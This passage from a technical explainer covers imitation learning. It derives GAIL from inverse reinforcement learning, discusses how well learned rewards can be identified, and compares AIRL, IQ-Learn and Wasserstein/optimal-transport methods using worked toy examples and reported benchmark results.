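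Training the policy on the same criterion proved intractable, so Wu and colleagues update the policy using a fixed risk measure instead. Their default is the CVaR of the worst 5% of returns. The learner's caution therefore comes partly from a setting the designer chose, not only from the demonstrations.

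## How the distance produces a reward

The function that best separates the expert from the learner can serve as a reward. It is high where the expert spends more time than the learner, so a learner that maximises it moves towards the expert's behaviour. Ho and Ermon reached the same idea from inverse reinforcement learning, by showing that training a policy on the inferred reward minimises a distance between occupancy measures.

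### From inverse reinforcement learning to a distance

The derivation uses a form of reinforcement learning that pays a bonus for randomness. The learner looks for the policy π that maximises

Σ₍ₛ,ₐ₎ ρ_π(s,a) r(s,a) + βH(π),

where H(π) = −Σ₍ₛ,ₐ₎ ρ_π(s,a) log π(a|s) is the policy's average entropy and β > 0 is the weight of the bonus. The solution is the soft-optimal policy for r. It gives every action some probability, and more to actions that lead to more reward.

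The IRL step chooses the reward under which the expert does best compared with the soft-optimal policy for that same reward:

max over r of { Σ ρ_E r − max over π of [Σ ρ_π r + βH(π)] − ψ(r) }.

Here ψ is a convex penalty on rewards. Without one, a reward that can take any shape will also fit the accidents of a small set of demonstrations. Subtracting a maximum is the same as adding the minimum of the negative, so the problem becomes

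max over r, min over π of { Σ (ρ_E − ρ_π) r − βH(π) − ψ(r) }.

Ho and Ermon now swap the maximum and the minimum. The swap requires an expression that is convex in the variable being minimised and concave in the one being maximised. They therefore search over occupancy measures, which form a convex set, instead of over policies. The expression is linear in ρ apart from −βH, which is strictly convex, and it is concave in r because ψ is convex. After the swap, r appears only in the inner maximum, which has a name of its own:

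min over π of { ψ*(ρ_E − ρ_π) − βH(π) }, where ψ*(x) = sup over r of { Σ x(s,a) r(s,a) − ψ(r) }.

The function ψ* is the convex conjugate of ψ. It measures how far apart the two occupancy measures are, and the choice of ψ determines which distance is used.

Equal optimal values do not guarantee equal policies. IRL returns a single reward, r̃, and reinforcement learning then finds an optimal policy under r̃ alone. The policy that minimises the distance is optimal under r̃, because that policy and r̃ form a saddle point. The entropy term makes the objective strictly convex, so no other policy is optimal. Without that term (β = 0), r̃ could be constant, and reinforcement learning could then return any policy.

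The theorem also assumes that some reward attains the maximum. A soft-optimal policy gives every action a positive probability as long as rewards are finite, but the road expert never swerves. Without a penalty, an IRL algorithm would keep lowering the reward for swerving without reaching a maximum.

### Prices on mismatch

The convex conjugate can be pictured as a game. An opponent looks at the mismatch x = ρ_E − ρ_L and assigns a reward r to every state-action pair. The opponent's score is the resulting gap in average reward between expert and learner, minus a penalty ψ(r) on the chosen rewards. The highest possible score is ψ*(x).

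Suppose ψ(r) = ½ Σ r². For each pair, the opponent maximises xr − ½r² by setting r = x. Against the learner that swerves one time in ten, the opponent sets rewards of 0.526 for going straight, −0.053 for swerving and −0.474 for being in the ditch. The maximum total is half the sum of the squared rewards, or 0.25.

If ψ is constant, rewards of any size cost the opponent nothing, so any mismatch that they can exploit makes ψ* infinite. The learner must then maximise entropy subject to the constraint ρ(s,a) = ρ_E(s,a) for every pair. The rewards are the Lagrange multipliers of these constraints, which means that they act as prices. Each r(s,a) is what the learner receives per unit of time spent in that pair. An algorithm can find the prices by repeatedly solving for the soft-optimal policy and then correcting them:

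r(s,a) ← r(s,a) + η [ρ_E(s,a) − ρ_L(s,a)],

where η is a small step size. The price rises where the learner spends too little time and falls where it spends too much. Ho and Ermon point out that older IRL algorithms do essentially this, which is why they need so much computation.

Exact matching is also a poor goal when demonstrations are few. In a large environment, most state-action pairs never occur in the data, and a learner that matched the data exactly could never visit them. Penalising or restricting the reward relaxes this requirement.

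### Restricting the reward gives an IPM

Let ψ be 0 for every reward in a class F and infinite for every other reward. The opponent chooses freely within F and never leaves it, so

ψ*(ρ_E − ρ_L) = max over r in F of Σ (ρ_E − ρ_L) r.

This is the IPM over F if F also contains the negative of each of its members, possibly shifted by a constant. The best test function is therefore also the reward, so each class of rewards in the previous section gives an imitation algorithm. For example, the two classes of weighted features give the algorithms of Abbeel and Ng and of Syed and Schapire, with an entropy bonus added.

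The entropy bonus pulls the learner away from an exact match, and the size of F determines how far. Suppose F contains all rewards between 0 and 1, and β = 1. As long as the learner sometimes swerves, the best critic assigns 1 to going straight on the road and 0 to everything else. The soft-optimal policy for this reward swerves with probability 0.019 and spends 14.7% of its discounted time in the ditch, partly because a driver there can get the full bonus by choosing at random between two useless actions. If rewards can go up to 2, the probability of swerving falls to about one in a million. Ho and Ermon state the general rule that enlarging F weakens the influence of entropy.

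### The penalty behind GAIL

Ho and Ermon wanted to allow rewards of any shape, as the constant penalty does, without demanding an exact match. For GAIL they chose a penalty that is infinite unless the reward is positive everywhere. Written for rewards instead of their costs, it is

ψ(r) = Σ ρ_E [r − log(1 − e⁻ʳ)].

The penalty is an average over the expert's data. It is smallest at r = log 2, or about 0.69, and rises without limit as r approaches zero or grows very large. Putting it into the definition of ψ* cancels the term ρ_E r:

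Σ (ρ_E − ρ_L) r − ψ(r) = Σ ρ_E log(1 − e⁻ʳ) − Σ ρ_L r.

Now write r = −log(1 − D), where D(s,a) lies between 0 and 1. The right-hand side becomes

Σ ρ_E log D + Σ ρ_L log(1 − D).

This is the standard score for a classifier that receives a state-action pair and estimates the probability D that it came from the expert. (Ho and Ermon use D for the probability that it came from the learner.) The best classifier is D = ρ_E/(ρ_E + ρ_L), and its score is twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence between ρ_E and ρ_L, minus log 4. GAIL therefore minimises that divergence minus the entropy bonus.

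The same classifier score drives generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another, the discriminator, tries to tell them from real ones. In GAIL, the policy takes the place of the image generator. Training repeats a short loop:

1. Run the current policy and record the states and actions it visits.
2. Adjust the classifier slightly so that it separates these pairs better from the expert's.
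3. Adjust the policy slightly by reinforcement learning, with −log(1 − D) as the reward.

The policy takes only one step per round, so the loop avoids solving a whole reinforcement-learning problem for each new reward. Ho and Ermon took that step with trust region policy optimisation, which limits how far the action probabilities can move at once. This limit keeps noisy gradient estimates from changing the policy too much.

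Implementations differ in how they turn D into a reward. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) describes two common choices, −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and log D, which is never positive. Both rise with D, but they can train different behaviour when an episode may end early. A positive reward at every step favours prolonging the episode, and a negative one favours ending it quickly, whatever the expert did. *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (2021) also warns that such rewards may be biased.

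### The 2016 experiments

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a humanoid walk. Their experts were policies trained on the true reward, and each demonstration contained about 50 state-action pairs. The table gives average returns for the smallest set of demonstrations on four of the tasks.

| Task and number of demonstrations | Expert | Behaviour cloning | Feature matching | GAIL |
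|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 4 | 4,463 | −494 | 734 | 4,516 |
| Ant, 4 | 4,228 | 1,612 | −2,053 | 3,187 |
| Humanoid, 80 | 9,575 | 1,398 | 5,093 | 10,201 |
| Reacher, 4 | −4.1 | −11.0 | not reported | −67.2 |

GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance on the walking robots. On the humanoid, cloning still reached less than 60% with 240 demonstrations. On Reacher, in which an arm moves to a target, cloning needed less data than GAIL. The comparison was slightly unfair to cloning, which trained on only 70% of the demonstrations because the rest were used to decide when to stop training.

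GAIL reduced the number of demonstrations needed but required more interaction with the environment. The humanoid runs used 1,500 rounds of 50,000 state-action pairs, or 75 million in all. Ho and Ermon said the amount of interaction was comparable to what the experts had needed to learn from the true reward.

The entropy weight was also zero on every task except Reacher, where a weight of 0.001 improved the return with four demonstrations from −67.2 to −32.4. Most runs therefore left out the term that makes the policy unique in the proof. The results are good evidence for the training loop, but little evidence about whether the final critic is a reward that explains the expert.

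GAIL has done less well with a single demonstration. When Chen, Zou and colleagues reran it on newer versions of the walking tasks (*Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, 2025), it reached 97% of the expert's return on Hopper, a one-legged robot, but only 17% on Ant and 9% on Humanoid.

### What the critic contains at a match

If training succeeds completely, so that ρ_L = ρ_E, every function in F has the same average under both policies. Under a plain IPM, the maximum difference between the averages is then zero, and every function attains it. The critic can therefore be any member of F, including one that scores the ditch higher than the road.

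GAIL's critic is more definite but no more useful. As *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* notes, once the policies match, a fully trained classifier outputs 1/2 for both policies' state-action pairs. The reward is then log 2 for all of them, so a new policy would learn little from it. In the road example, the reward for going straight falls from 1.13 against the original learner to 0.69 at the match. For the ditch, the ideal classifier outputs 0 as long as the learner sometimes goes there. Once the learner stops going there, the formula gives 0/0, and the output depends on how the neural network generalises. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) acknowledges that GAIL's rewards serve to match occupancies but may not correspond to a true reward.

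This is consistent with the duality, under which the learned policy is soft-optimal for some reward. At a saddle point, the reward must be a best choice for the opponent against the learner, and the learner must be soft-optimal for that reward. When the learner matches the expert under an IPM, every function in F meets the first condition, but only a few rewards make the expert's policy soft-optimal. If F contains one of these, the match can be exact and the saddle-point reward can still be informative.

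GAIL generally cannot both match the expert exactly and learn a reward that varies between state-action pairs. At an exact match, the reward from the optimal discriminator is constant on every visited pair, and if the policies visit every pair, the soft-optimal policy for that reward maximises entropy. Unless the expert also maximises entropy, a GAIL learner with an entropy bonus must therefore differ from the expert by enough to keep the reward uneven. Without the bonus, the learner can match the expert exactly, but the reward is then constant on the visited pairs.

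### The rewards that make the expert soft-optimal

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, found every reward for which a given policy is soft-optimal. Let V(s) be the soft value of state s, meaning the expected discounted sum of future rewards and entropy bonuses under the soft-optimal policy. The soft value of taking action a first is

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)],

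where the expectation is over the next state s′. The soft-optimal policy is π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/β). Take logarithms, put the expert's policy in place of π, and rearrange:

r(s,a) = β log π_E(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)].

The expert's behaviour determines only the logarithm, so V can be any function of the state. For any V, defining r by the formula gives Q(s,a) = β log π_E(a|s) + V(s). Since the action probabilities add up to 1, β log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/β) equals V(s), so V satisfies the equation that defines the soft value. That equation has only one solution when γ is below 1, so V is the soft value and π_E is the soft-optimal policy.

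Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The policy provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. This leaves one number per state undetermined in the reward.

Suppose the road expert, instead of driving perfectly, swerves with probability 0.01 on the road and chooses at random in the ditch. With β = 1, all four rewards in the table make this policy soft-optimal.

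| Reward | V(road) | V(ditch) | Road, straight | Road, swerve | Ditch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities only | 0 | 0 | −0.01 | −4.61 | −0.69 |
| Depends only on the state | 12.04 | 6.93 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 0 |
| Pays for the ditch | 0.10 | 16.93 | 0 | −19.74 | 1 |
| Smallest average square | 1.09 | −2.83 | 0.10 | −0.98 | −0.98 |

The third reward is positive while the driver sits in the ditch but imposes a penalty of 19.74 for getting there, and the expert's data cannot rule it out. The terms containing V are potential shaping. Over a whole run, their discounted expected sum telescopes to V at the starting state, which no policy can influence. They can, however, affect a driver that faces different dynamics. Cao and colleagues prove that watching the expert in a second, sufficiently different environment can determine the reward up to a constant.

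The first row sets V to zero, so the reward is the log-probability of the expert's action. A driver with this reward has no reason to plan, because every state has a soft value of zero. According to Cao and colleagues, many IRL methods tacitly assume that the demonstrator is short-sighted in this way.

The formula requires an expert whose action probabilities depend on how much worse one action is than another. If the expert swerves one time in a hundred, that frequency shows how much worse swerving is in units of β, which the theorem takes as known, but if the expert never swerves, we learn only that swerving is worse. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the result to other strongly convex bonuses, but not to deterministic experts or those that take the best action except for occasional uniformly random choices. *Fast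 Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to continuous states and actions with a fixed number of steps. In that setting, the reward is also undetermined on state-action pairs that the soft-optimal policy visits with probability zero, because changing it there does not affect behaviour.

### Which reward an algorithm leaves behind

If adversarial training goes well, the last critic reflects little beyond the learner's small remaining errors and noise from the final updates, which limits its value to a user who wants to keep it as a reward.

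Critics from earlier in training contain more information, but each describes a different learner. Arenz and Neumann (2020), in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods*, explain that the adversarial reward for the KL divergence KL(ρ_L‖ρ_E) is, up to a constant, log(ρ_E/ρ_L) for the current policy. A large policy update changes ρ_L and makes the reward out of date. The road learner that swerves one time in ten receives a bonus of log(1/0.474) = 0.75 for going straight. Once it has stopped swerving, the correct bonus is zero. The sequence of critics can therefore guide a learner step by step even when no single critic would make a good reward for a new learner.

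AIRL, the adversarial method that minimises this KL divergence, keeps a part of the critic that doesn't become constant when the learner matches the expert. It writes the classifier's log-odds, log(D/(1 − D)), as f(s,a) − log π_L(a|s), where π_L is the learner's known policy and f is learned. At a match, D is 1/2 and the log-odds are zero, so f(s,a) = log π_E(a|s). This is the reward in the first row of the table, for which the expert is soft-optimal.

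A common variant splits f further into g + γh(s′) − h(s). If g depends only on the state, h has to take the role of V, and in the road example g becomes the second row, up to a constant. This separation requires deterministic dynamics and a true reward that does not depend on actions.

The original justification for AIRL was that its classifier update follows the gradient of maximum-entropy IRL. Arenz and Neumann show that the two gradients agree only after convergence, and only if the learner matches the expert perfectly. They instead justify AIRL by treating f as a reward that stays valid as the policy changes. With an ideal classifier, any policy that improves on the current reward also moves closer to the expert, so the policy updates need not be small.

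The remaining option is to treat the reward as the outer variable, as in the price-setting algorithm, and train a policy on each new reward. With an entropy bonus, the policy at convergence is soft-optimal for the returned reward. If the policy also matches the expert, that reward belongs to the family above. Chen and colleagues use this design, which also increases the likelihood of the expert's actions. Starting from one demonstration, their method came within 8% of the expert's return or exceeded it on all five walking robots. It took 96 to 178 seconds per iteration, compared with 3 to 14 for GAIL.

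Chen and colleagues present these returns as evidence of reward recovery, but a return measures the policy trained alongside the reward and could be just as high for the reward that favors the ditch. A direct comparison on a 7 × 7 grid is better evidence. The true reward was the negative distance to a target, and the recovered map closely resembled it. For that test they restricted the reward to depend on the state alone, which removes much of the freedom in V.

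### IQ-Learn: policy and reward in one function

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, avoid both the adversary and the inner loop by learning only Q. With β = 1, any function Q(s,a) determines a soft value, a policy and a reward:

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a)

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s′)].

The policy is automatically soft-optimal for the reward, so there is nothing left to minimise over policies. The learner's average reward plus entropy also telescopes, to (1 − γ) times the average soft value of the starting states. What remains is a single maximisation over Q:

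max over Q of { Σ ρ_E r − (1 − γ) E[V(s₀)] − ψ(r) }.

This objective is concave in Q for the penalties that Garg and colleagues analyse. The penalty again determines the distance. In most of their experiments, they penalised the average squared reward, which gives the χ² divergence, an f-divergence. They found W1 harder to stabilise on complex tasks.

In this objective, V comes from ψ if ρ_E satisfies the flow constraint. The first two terms then add up to Σ ρ_E log π(a|s), the behaviour-cloning objective. Adding any function of the state to Q doesn't change the policy or these terms, so only ψ determines which reward in the family is returned. With unlimited data from the imperfect road expert and a very weak penalty on the expert's squared rewards, IQ-Learn would return the reward in the last row of the table, even if the true reward were the one in the second row.

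Garg and colleagues claim that their recovered rewards are "highly predictive" of the true ones, and report correlations ranging from 0.99 for Hopper and pole balancing to 0.67 for the video game Pong. GAIL's reward also had a correlation of 0.90 on Hopper, although the theory does not predict that it will resemble the true reward when the learner matches the expert.

The Hopper figure compares totals for whole episodes, which is a lenient test. Suppose the true road reward is the second row of the table and an algorithm recovers the third, which rewards being in the ditch. The step-by-step correlation between them, weighted by the expert's discounted time, is −0.17. But all drives start on the road, so the V terms telescope and every drive's discounted total differs from the true total by the same constant, which makes the correlation between totals exactly 1. The V terms would not cancel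 as neatly in undiscounted totals, but those totals have another weakness on Hopper. An episode ends when the robot falls, so even a reward of 1 per step would give long, successful episodes higher totals than short ones.

A high step-by-step correlation would be more convincing, though not conclusive. The second and last rows of the table have a correlation of 0.94, but they differ at the moment of swerving. The true reward is the same there as anywhere else on the road, while the recovered reward is as low as in the ditch. Swerving takes up less than 1% of the expert's time, so this difference barely affects the correlation.

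IQ-Learn's imitation results are strong but uneven. In Garg and colleagues' humanoid experiment with one demonstration, IQ-Learn's return was 5,227, compared with 5,313 for the expert and 233 for GAIL. When Chen and colleagues reran the experiment with a newer simulator and standardised batch sizes and training lengths, IQ-Learn's return was 1,848, still more than three times GAIL's but well below an expert's 5,501.

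## Wasserstein matching and rewards from transport plans

When the learner and the expert visit different states, GAIL's classifier can tell them apart perfectly, and its reward no longer provides a direction for improvement. The Wasserstein distance W1 still measures how far apart their distributions are. An algorithm can compute W1 by training a critic or by finding a transport plan for moving probability mass from one distribution to the other, and the two methods produce different rewards.

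### Two ways to compute one distance

A transport plan Γ(x,y) specifies how much mass to move from each of the learner's points x to each of the expert's points y. The mass leaving x must equal the learner's share of time there, and the mass arriving at y must equal the expert's share. The ground cost d(x,y) is the distance between the two points, and W1 is the total cost of the cheapest plan:

W1 = min over Γ of Σ Γ(x,y) d(x,y).

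The critic form is the IPM over 1-Lipschitz functions. For any plan and any 1-Lipschitz function f,

Σ ρ_E f − Σ ρ_L f = Σ Γ(x,y) [f(y) − f(x)] ≤ Σ Γ(x,y) d(x,y),

so no critic can score more than any plan costs. By the Kantorovich-Rubinstein theorem, the best critic scores exactly what the cheapest plan costs. This requires f(y) − f(x) = d(x,y) wherever the plan moves mass from x to y. The best critic therefore climbs as steeply as the Lipschitz condition allows along every route from learner to expert.

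Suppose a learner visits positions 0, 1 and 3 on a line and the expert visits 0, 2 and 3, with a weight of 1/3 on each visit. The optimal transport plan leaves the mass at 0 and 3 in place and moves the mass at 1 to 2, so the Wasserstein distance is 1/3. An optimal critic only has to rise by 1 between positions 1 and 2, which both f(x) = x and f(x) = −|x − 2| do. Used as a reward, however, f(x) = x encourages the learner to keep moving right forever, while f(x) = −|x − 2| encourages it to stop at 2.

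Each visit's reward is minus the cost of transporting its mass under the plan. The learner's rewards are 0, −1/3 and 0, which add up to −W1. Because rewards are assigned to visits, the reward at a given position can change. If the learner spent all three visits at position 0, where the reward was zero, it would have to send a third of its mass to 2 and a third to 3, and its rewards would add up to −5/3. A plan also assigns no reward to positions the learner hasn't visited, whereas a critic has a value everywhere.

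### Training a Lipschitz critic

Xiao, Ziesche and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning*, kept GAIL's training loop but replaced the classifier with a Lipschitz critic. Their algorithm, WAIL, takes expert state-action pairs and a ground cost, for which they used the Euclidean distance. In each round it samples learner pairs x and expert pairs y, and adjusts a reward network r to increase

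E[r(y)] − E[r(x)] − (1/4ε) E[(r(y) − r(x) − d(x,y))₊²].

The subscript + means that negative values count as zero. One step of trust region policy optimisation then updates the policy, with r as the reward.

The last term enforces the Lipschitz condition approximately. It is zero as long as the reward rises from a learner point to an expert point by no more than the distance between them. In the example on the line, the best reward under this penalty rises by 1 + 6ε between positions 1 and 2, instead of by 1. With ε = 0.01, the larger of the two values used in the experiments, the excess is 6%.

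Other methods clip the network's weights or penalise steep gradients at sampled points. All of these are approximations. WAIL's penalty compares only learner points with expert points, so it does not directly limit how much the reward differs between two learner states.

Xiao and colleagues tested WAIL on nine control tasks. The table gives average returns on the walking robots with one demonstration of about 50 state-action pairs.

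| Task | Expert | GAIL | WAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 7,089 | 5,940 | 7,092 |
| Walker2d | 8,282 | 355 | 8,032 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,777 | −6,648 | 6,623 |
| Ant | 7,581 | 1,354 | 8,551 |
| Humanoid | 8,267 | 597 | 8,626 |

With 50 demonstrations, GAIL was slightly ahead on HalfCheetah and Ant. The Wasserstein method's advantage was largest when data were scarce, which fits the theory, because a few expert points rarely coincide with the learner's. But each figure is an average over 50 episodes of a trained policy, so it doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. They may vary a lot, since GAIL's return on Humanoid was 9,293 with 10 demonstrations and 2,580 with 80.

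At an exact match, any 1-Lipschitz function can serve as the critic, so it is too strong to say, as Xiao and colleagues do, that their critic remains a valid reward after training while GAIL's becomes constant. Their convergence theorem also assumes that the policy's steps shrink quickly, but their experiments used a fixed limit on step size.

### Rewards from a plan

Finding the optimal plan exactly means solving a linear program, and the computing time grows roughly with the cube of the number of points. Many algorithms therefore use Sinkhorn's method, which adds a penalty, weighted by ε, on plans that concentrate each point's mass on a few destinations. To find the plan, it fills a table with exp(−d(x,y)/ε) and alternately rescales the rows and columns until their totals match the two distributions.

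The result is a blurred plan. In the example on the line with ε = 1, the rewards for positions 0, 1 and 3 become −0.21, −0.40 and −0.10. The learner now receives a negative reward even where it coincides with the expert. A smaller ε sharpens the plan but makes the computation slower and numerically fragile.

*Imitation learning with Sinkhorn Distances* (Papagiannis and Li, 2020) uses such plans in an algorithm called Sinkhorn Imitation Learning (SIL). For each complete learner trajectory, SIL picks a random expert trajectory, computes the blurred plan between their state-action pairs, and penalizes each learner pair by its transport cost. The ground cost is the cosine distance between learned feature vectors (1 minus the cosine of the angle between them). The network that produces these features is trained to maximize the total transport cost, while the policy is trained to minimize it. SIL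 is therefore still adversarial, but its adversary changes the ground cost, and Sinkhorn's method computes the distance.

SIL outperformed GAIL most clearly when demonstrations were few. With two demonstrations on HalfCheetah, SIL's return was 4,665, compared with 765 for GAIL and 4,727 for the expert. With 16 on Humanoid, SIL reached 6,380 and GAIL 496, but with 32, GAIL scored higher, at 6,253 to SIL's 5,593. AIRL, the other adversarial method in the comparison, was close to SIL on most tasks apart from Humanoid.

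SIL has to wait for the end of an episode before it can compute any rewards. A slightly older algorithm, PWIL, avoids the wait by matching greedily. Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues (2020), in *Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning*, give each expert point the same capacity to receive mass. Whenever the learner acts, its new state-action pair sends its mass to the nearest expert points that still have room, and full points drop out. If this step costs c, the reward is

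r = 5 exp(−5Tc/√n),

where T is the length of the episode and n is the number of state and action dimensions. PWIL has no critic to train, and the demonstrations fix the rule for computing rewards in advance.

The capacities stop the learner from collecting the same reward repeatedly. Without them, a learner could stand at position 0 forever and score as well as a perfect imitator. When Dadashi and colleagues removed these capacities, performance dropped significantly on Ant, Walker2d and HalfCheetah.

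Greedy matching can overestimate W1, because it may match an early visit to an expert point that would be better matched to a later one. Suppose the learner on the line visits 3, then 1, then 0. Position 1 is equally close to 0 and 2. If its mass goes to 0, the last visit's mass has to go to 2, and the total cost is 1 instead of 1/3. In Dadashi and colleagues' experiments, however, the greedy cost stayed close to the true distance.

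PWIL's best result was on Humanoid, where it averaged a score above 7,000 from a single demonstration thinned to every twentieth step. Dadashi and colleagues point out that the usual threshold for solving the task, 5,000, corresponds to standing, whereas their robot ran. Training took 2.5 million interactions, compared with 75 million in Ho and Ermon's experiment. Much of that reduction may come from using a reinforcement-learning algorithm that reuses old data and from adding expert transitions to its memory at the start.

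They also tried 729 settings of Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC), a more data-efficient relative of GAIL, on the same task, and only seven averaged above 1,000. However, DAC did better than PWIL on Reacher and learned from fewer interactions on HalfCheetah and Ant.

### Labelling recorded behaviour

A transport plan can also assign rewards to previously recorded trajectories, with no further interaction. *Optimal Transport for Offline Imitation Learning* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) introduces optimal-transport reward labelling (OTR), which starts from a large set of trajectories without rewards and at least one demonstration. OTR runs Sinkhorn's method, with cosine distance, between the states of each recorded trajectory and those of the demonstration. It labels each state with its negative transport cost, rescaled by an exponential function. An offline reinforcement-learning algorithm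 then trains a policy on the labelled data.

Luo and colleagues tested OTR on nine datasets from three walking robots. With one demonstration, the normalised scores added up to 685.5, compared with 692.4 when the same learning algorithm used the true rewards. OTR took about a minute to label a million transitions.

The result shows that the labels were good enough for these datasets, but even fairly rough labels could work well here. Ordinary cloning scored 466.7, while cloning only the best 10% of trajectories, ranked by true return, scored 666.2, so separating good trajectories from mediocre ones was enough to recover most of the difference. Luo and colleagues also used the true rewards to choose the demonstration, taking the highest-scoring episode in each dataset.

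Any method that matches one trajectory at a time has difficulty with several demonstrations. Suppose one expert passes an obstacle on the left and another on the right. If the algorithm pools their states, a learner would have to visit both sides in a single run to match them exactly. Luo and colleagues compare each trajectory with every demonstration separately and keep the reward labels from the demonstration that gives the highest total reward. Zhu and colleagues describe a newer alternative that compares the learner with all the demonstrations jointly, averaging over one-dimensional projections to reduce computation.

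*Offline Imitation from Observation via Primal Wasserstein State Occupancy Matching* (Yan, Schwing and Wang, 2024) introduces PW-DICE, which matches a whole policy instead of separate trajectories. It needs only states from the expert, plus recorded states and actions from other behaviour. PW-DICE optimises the learner's occupancy measure and the transport plan together, subject to the flow constraint, which ensures that the occupancy measure belongs to a real policy. Two penalties keep the solution close to the recorded data and make the problem smooth enough for neural networks.

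In the solution, each learner state s has a loading charge u(s), the price of sending mass from it. PW-DICE weights each recorded action by the exponential of

[−u(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)] / ε₂,

where V is a learned value function, s′ is the next state and ε₂ sets the strength of the penalty for leaving the data. It then clones the recorded actions with these weights. The term −u(s) acts as the reward. For a true distance and without the extra penalties, −u is the Lipschitz critic, so the plan form ends up with the same reward as the critic form.

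In a controlled experiment, Yan and colleagues tested PW-DICE in random environments with 20 states and four actions, using datasets of 10 to 10,000 samples. PW-DICE had a smaller imitation gap than two methods based on f-divergences. But the ground cost was 1 between any two different states, which makes W1 equal to total variation, so the experiment does not test whether geometry helps. On four simulated robots, with a more informative ground cost, PW-DICE matched or outperformed the alternatives, while OTR performed poorly on most of the robots.

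### Choosing the ground cost

The ground cost determines which mistakes count as small, so the designer needs to use knowledge of the task to choose it. Suppose an expert walks down a corridor and the learner walks on the other side of a thin wall. If the ground cost is straight-line distance, the learner would earn a high reward for staying close to the wall. Measuring distance along walkable paths would instead penalize it for the full length of the detour back to the expert.

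Cosine distance has a different flaw, because it ignores the length of a vector. If the state lists position and speed, a robot at 1 metre moving at 1 metre per second has a cosine distance of zero from one at 10 metres moving at 10 metres per second.

This choice strongly affects performance in experiments. PWIL divides each dimension by its standard deviation in the demonstrations, and without this scaling Dadashi and colleagues found that performance dropped significantly on every task they tested except Hopper. When Papagiannis and Li replaced SIL's learned features with a fixed cosine distance on raw states and actions, the return on Humanoid with 16 demonstrations fell from 6,380 to 505.

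On Hopper with two demonstrations, the policy trained on the fixed cost was closer to the expert than the normal SIL policy, at 0.036 compared with 0.073 on the distance used for evaluation. Yet its return was only 265, compared with 3,377 for normal SIL. Unless 0.036 is a misprint, a policy can be very close to the expert in cosine distance and still fail at the task.

OTR succeeded with a fixed cosine distance, perhaps because it only had to rank recorded behaviour, much of which was already competent. SIL's learner started from scratch and had to improve by following the reward.

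Researchers increasingly learn the ground cost as well. Dadashi and colleagues trained a network to align corresponding moments in 25 human video demonstrations of a hand opening a door, then used distances between the network's outputs as the cost. The resulting policy opened the door consistently. PW-DICE learns features that place two states close together if recorded trajectories lead from one to the other, and adds a classifier's estimate of how typical a state is of the expert. Each part failed when Yan and colleagues tried it alone. Plain cosine distance plus the classifier also worked well, so it is unclear how much the learned features contributed.

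With such costs, the W1 performance bound no longer applies directly, because neither cosine distance nor PW-DICE's combination is a true metric. Zhu and colleagues recommend physical or goal-related distances where available, and say that a poor ground cost is one of the main reasons transport rewards are misleading.

Yan and colleagues prefer the plan form because, they say, the critic form requires Euclidean distance. The theorem allows any distance, and the restriction comes from the usual gradient penalty, which measures slopes in Euclidean terms. WAIL's pairwise penalty would work with any distance. A critic can also measure Euclidean distance between learned features.

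Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning*, take this last route. Before imitation begins, they train a value function on a small set of randomly generated states, so that its internal features reflect how states lead to one another. A critic then compares learner and expert states in that feature space. The method reached expert-level performance on several simulated robots from one or a few state-only episodes, and outperformed earlier Wasserstein and adversarial methods. But random behaviour may never reach the states a skilled robot visits, so distances between those states depend on how well the features generalise.

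If the learner and expert have different bodies or sensors, there may be no sensible distance between their states. Gromov-Wasserstein methods, which Zhu and colleagues also cover, look for a transport plan that preserves distances within each agent's set of states. They can match two routes of the same shape without directly comparing points on one with points on the other.

### The order of events

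An optimal plan between two trajectories does not depend on the order of their points. If the learner on the line visits 3, 1, 0 instead of 0, 1, 3, the optimal plan still has cost 1/3 and each position keeps its reward. PWIL's greedy costs can change with the order, as the tie at position 1 showed, but no rule in PWIL favours the expert's order.

This is harmless if the true reward depends only on position and every step counts equally, since both paths then earn the same total reward. It matters when success depends on something the recorded state leaves out. A closed cupboard looks the same before and after a robot puts a cup inside, so images alone may not distinguish putting the cup away from taking it out. Recording actions would help, but many demonstrations don't include them.

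One remedy is to limit how far apart in time two matched points may be. TemporalOT, a 2024 method that Zhu and colleagues describe, does this for image-based tasks. The table shows the limit applied to the example on the line, where the expert visits 0, 2 and 3.

| Largest time difference allowed | Cost of 0, 1, 3 | Cost of 3, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 1/3 | 7/3 |
| 1 step | 1/3 | 5/3 |
| 2 steps | 1/3 | 1/3 |

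A narrow window detects the reversal, but it also penalises harmless delays. Suppose the expert alternates between 0 and 1, and the learner does the same one step out of phase. If the window allows no time difference, the cost is 1, the same as if the learner were wrong at every step. Allowing a difference of one step reduces the cost to zero. Intermediate windows worked best in the TemporalOT experiments.

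Another remedy is to change what the plan matches. TemporalOT also compares short runs of consecutive images, so the direction of movement affects the cost. AILOT, another method from 2024, matches pairs consisting of a state and the state a few steps later, using features trained to reflect where the agent is heading. In the example on the line, pairing each position with the next, and the last with itself, gives a transport cost of 2/3 for the forward path and 8/3 for the reversed one.

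Neither remedy gives the policy a memory of past observations. With a time window, the same image can receive different rewards at different steps, and a policy whose only input is the current image cannot distinguish those steps.

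## Errors that accumulate over time

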